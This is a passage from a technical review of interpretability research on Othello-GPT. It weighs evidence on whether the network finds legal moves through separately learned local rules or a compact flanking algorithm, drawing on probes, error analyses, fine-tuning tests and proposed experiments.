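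Even a complete and regular set of rules could be a patchwork if the rules do not support one another. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* draws on the philosopher Votsis, who holds that evidence for one part of a unified hypothesis is also evidence for the rest. A human player who learns that flanking works from C2 expects it to work from C3, but Othello-GPT's detectors for the two squares have separate weights, and training on one need not improve the other.

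The same paper contrasts this with a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. It was trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and for a long time did well only on those pairs. Then its accuracy on the withheld pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. The Fourier transform of its scores was concentrated on a few frequencies, as expected if the scores depended mainly on the sum of the two numbers. According to the paper, this outcome depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions, and on a regularity that the architecture could represent. Othello-GPT's architecture, however, can represent the flanking rule only as multiple copies.

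### Shared structure in the board encoding

The board encoding is more unified than a list of 64 unrelated squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg replaced the usual linear probe, which learns a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and state, with one built from shared parts. It learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each state (which they call a colour), and a map from the residual stream to a matrix B. The score for a square s and a state c is

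score(s, c) = r(s)ᵀ · B · f(c)

This factorised probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers per square and two per state. It has 56,582 parameters, about 57.6% of the linear probe's 98,304.

Much of that saving comes from dropping one direction per square, since three states need only two. That alone would reduce the linear probe to 65,536 parameters, or 67% of its original size. The rest of the reduction comes from structure shared between squares.

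The factorised probe captures something that standard low-rank compression misses. Compressing the linear probe to the same size with that method reduced its accuracy to 85%, and getting back to 99% took about 1.5 times as many parameters as the factorised probe uses.

The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to neighbouring squares on the board, and most of the others belong to squares on the same row, column or diagonal. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. The figure was 24% for a control probe trained on random codes for real boards and 3% for random boards, so part of the geometry comes from nearby discs tending to have related states.

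Editing the board through the factorised probe changed the predicted moves almost without error. But the team does not claim that the network itself stores squares and colours as separate factors, and it did not study how this structure relates to the network's mechanisms.

*MetaOthello* gives evidence of sharing on a larger scale. Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained networks on pairs of games with different rules:

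| Game | When a move is legal | What happens to flanked discs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | It flanks an opponent's disc | All of them flip |
| NoMidFlip | It flanks an opponent's disc | Only the outermost two flip |
| DelFlank | It is next to an own disc | They leave the board |

In these mixed networks, a probe trained on one game could be used to edit the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probe. Another variant kept the rules of Classic but scrambled the names of the squares. The board directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation in each layer raised the similarity to 0.98. The same procedure on random directions gave 0.68.

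The network trained on Classic and NoMidFlip also has a small circuit that helps determine which game's rules it follows. The circuit runs from the layer 3 MLP through one attention head in layer 4 to the layer 4 MLP, counting layers from 0. The team tested it on openings possible in both games and measured the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one. Classic's share of that probability was 48% without steering, 68% when the team steered the circuit towards Classic, and 1% when they steered it towards NoMidFlip.

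Classic and NoMidFlip have the same test for legal moves and differ only in which discs flip, so this circuit selects between two versions of the board's history, not between two tests. The network behaved differently with DelFlank, which does have a different test. On sequences that fit both Classic and DelFlank, it favoured Classic early and its record of the DelFlank board deteriorated. Steering worked in layers 1 and 2 but had almost no effect in layer 4.

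The DelFlank results also show why we can't infer how the network computes legality from the structure of its board encoding alone. Flanking and adjacency are quite different tests, yet they use largely interchangeable board directions. If one encoding can support two different rules, it can also support two ways of computing the same rule. Even if the encoding were perfectly factorised, the MLP would still receive the board as a single vector, and each neuron would still take one fixed weighted sum of it.

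### Measurements that would separate the views

The most direct test would be to measure how far the network's actual rules compress under the symmetries of the board. Rotations and reflections group the 960 patterns into 128 classes. If patterns that differ only in their position on the board also count as the same, 12 classes remain, one for each number of flanked discs from one to six, along either a row or column or a diagonal. The formulas that Singh and colleagues extracted would be a better starting point than Lin and colleagues' survey, because the formulas are not limited to board patterns.

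The test should also measure how neurons group the patterns. Specifying a neuron's move takes about 6 bits, and specifying an arbitrary subset of that move's patterns takes 15 to 18 more, so describing the 610 pattern neurons without using any regularity takes about 13,000 bits. If every neuron covered whole lines, about 6,700 bits would be enough. If the arrangement also repeated under all eight symmetries of the board, the total would fall below 1,000 bits. A result near the top of this range would favour a collection of separately learned rules, and one near the bottom would favour a written-out algorithm.

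Comparing equivalent patterns would show where any irregularity comes from. Four of the board's eight symmetries, counting the one that changes nothing, preserve the starting position, so patterns related by them are equally common in random games. If equivalent patterns have different numbers of detectors, and those differences change when researchers retrain the network from different random weights, the differences are due to chance. If equivalent patterns have equal numbers of detectors but more common patterns have more, training has allocated neurons by usefulness.

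Researchers could test whether the architecture leads to separate local rules by training a transformer that receives the board itself, with one token per square. If it learned a single flanking test and applied it to every square, the separate rules in Othello-GPT would look like a consequence of putting the whole board into one vector. If it learned different rules for different regions, the local rules would have to come from training or from the data.

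A last experiment would test whether learning the flanking rule on some lines helps the network apply it on others. Researchers could train a new Othello-GPT as usual but ignore its prediction errors at every position where C2 is legal along the diagonal through D3. Those games would stay in the training data, and the network would still learn the rule everywhere else. If it then failed to predict C2 when only that diagonal made the move legal, that would show that the network learns the diagonal's rule separately from the others. If it predicted C2 normally, the network must have some way to carry the rule from one part of the board to another, which no single neuron can do.

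## What the model's errors and unfamiliar tests show

Most of the evidence so far comes from studying the network's internals. If Othello-GPT relies on separately learned rules, its behaviour might also show this, especially in its mistakes and on tasks unlike the one it learned.

### What the local-rule account predicts

Training strengthens a rule only when the rule improves a prediction. A network that learned each board pattern separately should therefore make few errors, mostly on rare patterns. It should also be worse at tracking discs that don't affect any current move, because no rule for a legal move uses them. It should transfer poorly to tasks that depend on the whole board, such as working out which player has more discs, because a rule about three squares on a diagonal doesn't help much with counting all the discs.

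Much of this behaviour is also consistent with a compact algorithm. Long lines are rare, but they are also harder for any method, because each extra square is another that the board encoding may have wrong. A loop that checks squares outward along a line would also ignore many discs, since it stops at the first square without an opponent disc. A general test for flanking is no more useful for counting discs than a list of patterns.

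Only the prediction about rare patterns can distinguish the two accounts, and only if researchers exclude errors in the board encoding and compare patterns of the same length. A compact algorithm should then do equally well on common and rare patterns, while separately learned rules should do worse on the rarer ones.

### Which mistakes the model makes

Lin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that Othello-GPT's mistakes might come from rare edge cases that its rules handle badly, and proposed investigating them. No study appears to have sorted the mistakes by board pattern since then. The clearest regularity reported is Garg's finding that the model's top move is illegal about 23 times as often just after a pass as it is overall.

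Passes are rare, and the mistakes that follow them point to a problem in the board encoding more than in the rules for legal moves. A network that encoded disc ownership wrongly after a pass would make mistakes whichever method it used to find legal moves.

An illegal move alone does not show what went wrong. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sorts the mistakes of chess-playing models into types, only two of which clearly point to an incorrect internal representation of the board. Others, such as moving a bishop horizontally, could come from that, a poor grasp of the rules or a wrong record of the game.

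Othello-GPT's mistakes should be easier to sort, because a probe can read the encoded board and a short program can list the legal moves on it. An illegal move that would be legal on the encoded board probably comes from an error in the encoding, while one that is illegal there too probably comes from the step from the board to the moves. At Garg's overall error rate, collecting 1,000 mistakes would take about 1.7 million positions, or roughly 30,000 games, which a computer can easily generate.

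Legal moves that the model misses would be a better test of Lin and colleagues' idea than illegal top moves, and they are much more common (about one in 143, judging by Maar's results). If a pattern has no detector, the model should score a legal move too low, but an illegal move will rank first only if all the other legal moves also score badly. If missing detectors cause the missed moves, most of those moves should be legal along only one line, and the pattern on that line should have no detector.

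### How much probability goes to illegal moves

Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by sampling each move from the model's predicted probabilities. In 885 of them, every move was legal. They also tracked the probability that the model gave to illegal moves, which reached 7.1% at move 58. This seems hard to reconcile with the top-move error rate of 0.01% that Li and colleagues reported.

Part of the answer is what the curve measures. The caption presents 7.1% as the probability of an illegal move at move 58, but the appendix describes a cumulative quantity:

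1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to illegal moves at each step, so the formula gives the chance of at least one illegal move so far. A constant 0.13% per move is enough for this chance to reach 7.1% after 58 moves. The curve would rise even if the model were equally accurate throughout the game, so the rise is not evidence that the model gets worse.

An illegal move occurred in 11.5% of the sampled games, which implies a slightly higher rate of about 0.21% per move. The curve is probably lower because it drops each game after its first illegal move, so the remaining games are increasingly those the model handles well. It also leaves out positions where a player has to pass.

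The top-move test ignores every move except the highest-ranked one. Suppose the model assigns a 12.4% probability to each of eight legal moves and spreads the remaining 0.8% over the illegal ones. Its top move is legal, but a move sampled from its probabilities would be illegal about once in 125 tries. Even if the model put 7.1% on illegal moves in a single position, its top move would usually be legal.

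This stray probability could arise even if the model missed no patterns. Softmax never gives a move a probability of exactly zero, and by Nanda's rough figures, legal moves score about 9 logits above illegal ones. With 8 legal and 52 illegal moves, that gap gives the illegal moves a total probability of 52 × e⁻⁹ / 8, or about 0.08%. Over 58 moves, this adds up to a 4.5% chance of at least one illegal move. With only two legal moves, the same gap gives illegal moves 0.36% in a single position. The limited gap could therefore account for most of the 7.1% even if the model ranked every legal move above every illegal one, so the 7.1% isn't a reason to prefer either local rules or a compact procedure as the explanation.

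### Different openings that lead to the same board

Even a perfect record on next moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and always gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

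They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead. The compression test takes two move sequences that lead to the same board and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different boards and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal on one board but not on the other. A continuation can be several moves long, and the model accepts it if it gives every move a probability above a small threshold.

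Vafa and colleagues ran these tests on the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games did well on both tests, but the one trained on championship games did poorly. When two openings led to the same board, the championship network usually failed to treat them alike. They then replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves. The random-game network still produced near-perfect games, while the championship network failed immediately.

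The network with the well-studied pattern neurons passed. The failures came from a network with the same architecture but different training data, so they are not evidence that Othello-GPT's local rules are fragile.

The championship training set has about 130,000 games and the random set more than 20 million, but size alone probably does not explain the failures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained several language models on equal numbers of games from each set and tested them on new games of the same kind. After 20,000 games, a GPT-2 model trained from scratch did better on this usual test with championship games, where its top move was illegal 17.7% of the time, than with random games, where the rate was 26.8%. Expert games probably stay closer to familiar sequences of moves, so a model can predict them well while tracking the board less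 accurately, until an unexpected move departs from those sequences.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in models that predict the turns of taxi routes through Manhattan. Two of these models were the same size and almost always predicted a possible turn. When the team replaced 10% of turns with random legal ones, the model trained on random walks still completed every test route validly, while the model trained on near-shortest routes completed only 3%. Training on random sequences, which cover more unusual situations, seems to help considerably.

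To pass these tests, a network needs a good board encoding and a method for finding legal moves that works on unfamiliar boards. The list of patterns and the compact loop both work on such boards, so the results do not show which method Othello-GPT uses. They do count against the assumption that a network built from local rules must fail when a game takes an unusual course.

### Fine-tuning on arbitrary labels

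Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a different test, which they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike a linear probe, it does not look for the board inside the network. It examines how the network generalises from a small new dataset, in four steps:

1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all move sequences leading to the same board share a label.
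2. Fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record the labels it then predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 datasets in total.

The score for respecting state measures how often two sequences that lead to the same board get the same predicted label. The score for distinguishing state measures how often sequences that lead to different boards get different labels. Both run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for an ideal one. A model that gave every sequence the same label would respect state perfectly and never distinguish it, so the scores are only meaningful together.

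The team tested five architectures: a basic recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a longer memory), a 12-layer transformer, and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2. They trained each on 20 million games and held out another 3.8 million, which matches the size of Li and colleagues' random-game dataset. Between 99.2% and 99.9% of the models' top moves were legal. For the probe, the team used 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves, so that a model could not score well just by recognising which squares players had taken.

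| Architecture | Respecting state: untrained | Respecting state: pretrained | Distinguishing state: untrained | Distinguishing state: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training the transformer to predict moves barely changed its score for respecting state and lowered its score for distinguishing state. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models do not use the board as the basis for learning new tasks.

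Even a network that encodes the board perfectly would probably get imperfect scores. Besides the board state, Othello-GPT's residual stream records which disc a player has just placed and which discs have just flipped. Two sequences that lead to the same board can differ in both, and fine-tuning may lead the model to use those differences.

The distinguishing score also uses random labels, so even nearly identical boards get unrelated labels. A network that encodes the 64 squares separately should tend to give similar outputs for boards that differ on only a few squares, and reordering the moves of one opening is likely to produce such boards. This tendency is useful for most real tasks, but it lowers the score.

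The scores also change with the number of labelled sequences. With 10, the pretrained transformer scored 0.862 for respecting state and 0.363 for distinguishing it. With 500, it scored 0.578 and 0.853, so no single pair of scores describes what the network has learned.

The team also fine-tuned the models on three real properties of the board. The table gives the transformer's accuracy.

| Task | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on moves |
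|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether Black has more discs along the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves greatly helped the model with other tasks, even counting discs, which depends on the whole board. This contradicts the simple prediction that a network with local rules should transfer poorly. The network can reuse its board encoding for other tasks however it finds legal moves, and counting discs mainly requires adding up the squares.

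Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores also did better on these tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. They give the correlations without a sign, and the sign matters. They combined the two scores into one ratio:

respecting state / (1 − distinguishing state)

Across all ten models in the paper's table, the recalculated correlations between this ratio and accuracy match the published ones in size but are negative (about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so models with better ratios tended to do worse. Much of this comes from the untrained recurrent network, which has by far the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy on the edge task. But among the five pretrained models alone, the correlations are still around −0.6 to −0.7. On this evidence, the probe scores are a poor guide to whether a model can use the board for something new.

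The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.458 for pairs of different Othello boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four architectures showed the same pattern. The models therefore tend to group boards by their legal next moves, but only partly, since complete grouping would give a score of 0 for pairs with the same moves. Boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common, which would produce a similar difference. Comparing pairs of boards that differ on equal numbers of squares would separate the two explanations.

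In a related experiment, the team fine-tuned Mamba to output the board itself. Its boards often contained mistakes, but their legal moves frequently matched those of the true board. Some matches would occur by chance, because a wrong disc often leaves the legal moves unchanged. Changing the same number of discs at random and measuring how often the legal moves still match would provide a useful baseline.

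Vafa and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues' work as support for the view that the Othello models rely on heuristics instead of the board, but the two findings are less closely connected than this suggests. Othello-GPT's pattern neurons detect legal moves by reading the board encoding, so a network can use local rules and the board together. Any network trained to predict legal moves must also have scores for them near its output, where training on a new task can easily draw on them, whether the network computed the scores with local rules or with the compact algorithm.

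### Squares that affect no current move

Training can favour some squares over others even without local rules. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn call a filled square useful if changing its owner would change the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise. They trained a six-layer transformer on 5.12 million random games and found that linear probes read useful squares more accurately than useless ones. The gap existed throughout the network and grew with depth.

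To explain it, the team divided the training signal that shapes the encoding at a given point in a game into three parts:

- The direct signal comes from the error in predicting the very next move.
- The pre-cached signal comes from errors in later predictions, which depend on this encoding because attention heads look back at it.
- The shared signal comes from errors that do not depend on this encoding at all. It still has an effect, because the network uses the same weights at every point in the game.

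The team then trained the network twice, with the same starting weights and the same order of games. The first run provided the probe directions of the finished network. During the second run, they calculated how far each part of the signal moved the probes' readings towards their final values, and added up the results for each part. A positive total means that part of the signal helped build the encoding. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

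| Training signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct signal helps the network learn useful squares but has no clear effect on useless ones. The network still learns the useless squares, though less well, because a disc that is irrelevant now may matter later, and the weights that encode it are also used in positions where it matters.

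This explanation rests on the rules of Othello and the training objective, so it applies however the network finds legal moves. If none of the lines through a disc contains an empty square, the disc's owner cannot affect any legal move. A mistake about the owner then doesn't change the ideal prediction, and training on next-move error does nothing to correct it. A network that ran the compact algorithm perfectly would get the same weak signal about such discs, and might also group boards by their legal moves when fine-tuned.

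The evidence comes from a single pair of matching runs, so the confidence intervals do not show how much the results would vary between networks. The team also calculated the signals only for the 16 central squares at every fourth move. Useless discs may be harder to track for other reasons, for example if they flip more often. The mechanism is still plausible, and it accounts for the weaker tracking without requiring local rules. It affects how well the model encodes the board but does not explain how the later layers use that encoding.

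### Other language models and smaller networks

Yuan and Søgaard tested whether the original results extend beyond a small GPT model. They used seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The largest had about 7 billion parameters. After training on the full set of random games, every model ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1% of the time.

The models needed a great many games to reach this level. For GPT-2 trained from scratch, the error rate fell as follows:

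| Random games in training | Top move illegal |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 26.8% |
| 200,000 | 13.6% |
| 2 million | 10.4% |
| Full set (about 24 million) | under 0.1% |

Two million games contain over 100 million moves, so one might expect a network learning a single flanking test to have mastered it by then. The slow improvement fits separately learned rules slightly better. But the errors could also come from tracking flips, the harder part of the task, or from shorter training on the smaller sets. Measuring how accurately each model encodes the board would show whether its errors come from that encoding or from the step that turns it into legal moves.

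The team also had the models predict two moves at once. Even with the full training set, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%, far higher than two ordinary predictions would produce. Random games contain no plans to learn, although Yuan and Søgaard present this as a test of longer-term planning. Othello-GPT also seems to keep track of the board after making its own moves, since Cao and colleagues found only about 0.2% illegal moves per step in games it generated. The high error rate may come from the set-up, because the test's formula conditions both predictions on the game before the first of the two moves.

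Yuan and Søgaard's main evidence for a board representation is a comparison between models. They took the last-layer activations of two models at the same points in the same games, fitted a linear map from one set to the other, and measured the cosine similarity of the aligned vectors. On random games, the similarity ranged from 73% to 97%. They conclude that the models learn similar features of the board.

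This comparison is weaker evidence than a probe, because it never uses the actual board. Two models could match because both encode the latest move, the move number and which squares are filled. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games their top moves were illegal between 27% and 38% of the time. Similar activations in models this inaccurate cannot show that they have worked out the full board. One pair, BART and Mistral, scored higher when the method ran without information about which positions corresponded (97%) than with it (79%), which suggests that something other than matching boards can raise the score.

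*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, the 2023 study by Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, examined transformers with as few as one layer and found that both the board encoding and its influence on predictions depended on the number of layers. A one-layer model has only one MLP, so it cannot complete the board in one MLP and find the legal moves in a later one. Its results are therefore better evidence of what it takes to encode the board than of how Othello-GPT gets from the board to legal moves.

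Narrowing the network would test the local rules better than removing layers. Since 304 neurons are enough to check every line along which a move can flank discs, researchers could keep all eight layers but shrink the MLPs until the later layers had fewer than 304 neurons in total. If the network still found nearly all legal moves, it could not be using a separate neuron for every line. If it began to miss moves along the rarest lines first, while still encoding the board accurately, that would be much stronger evidence for separately learned rules than any errors reported so far.
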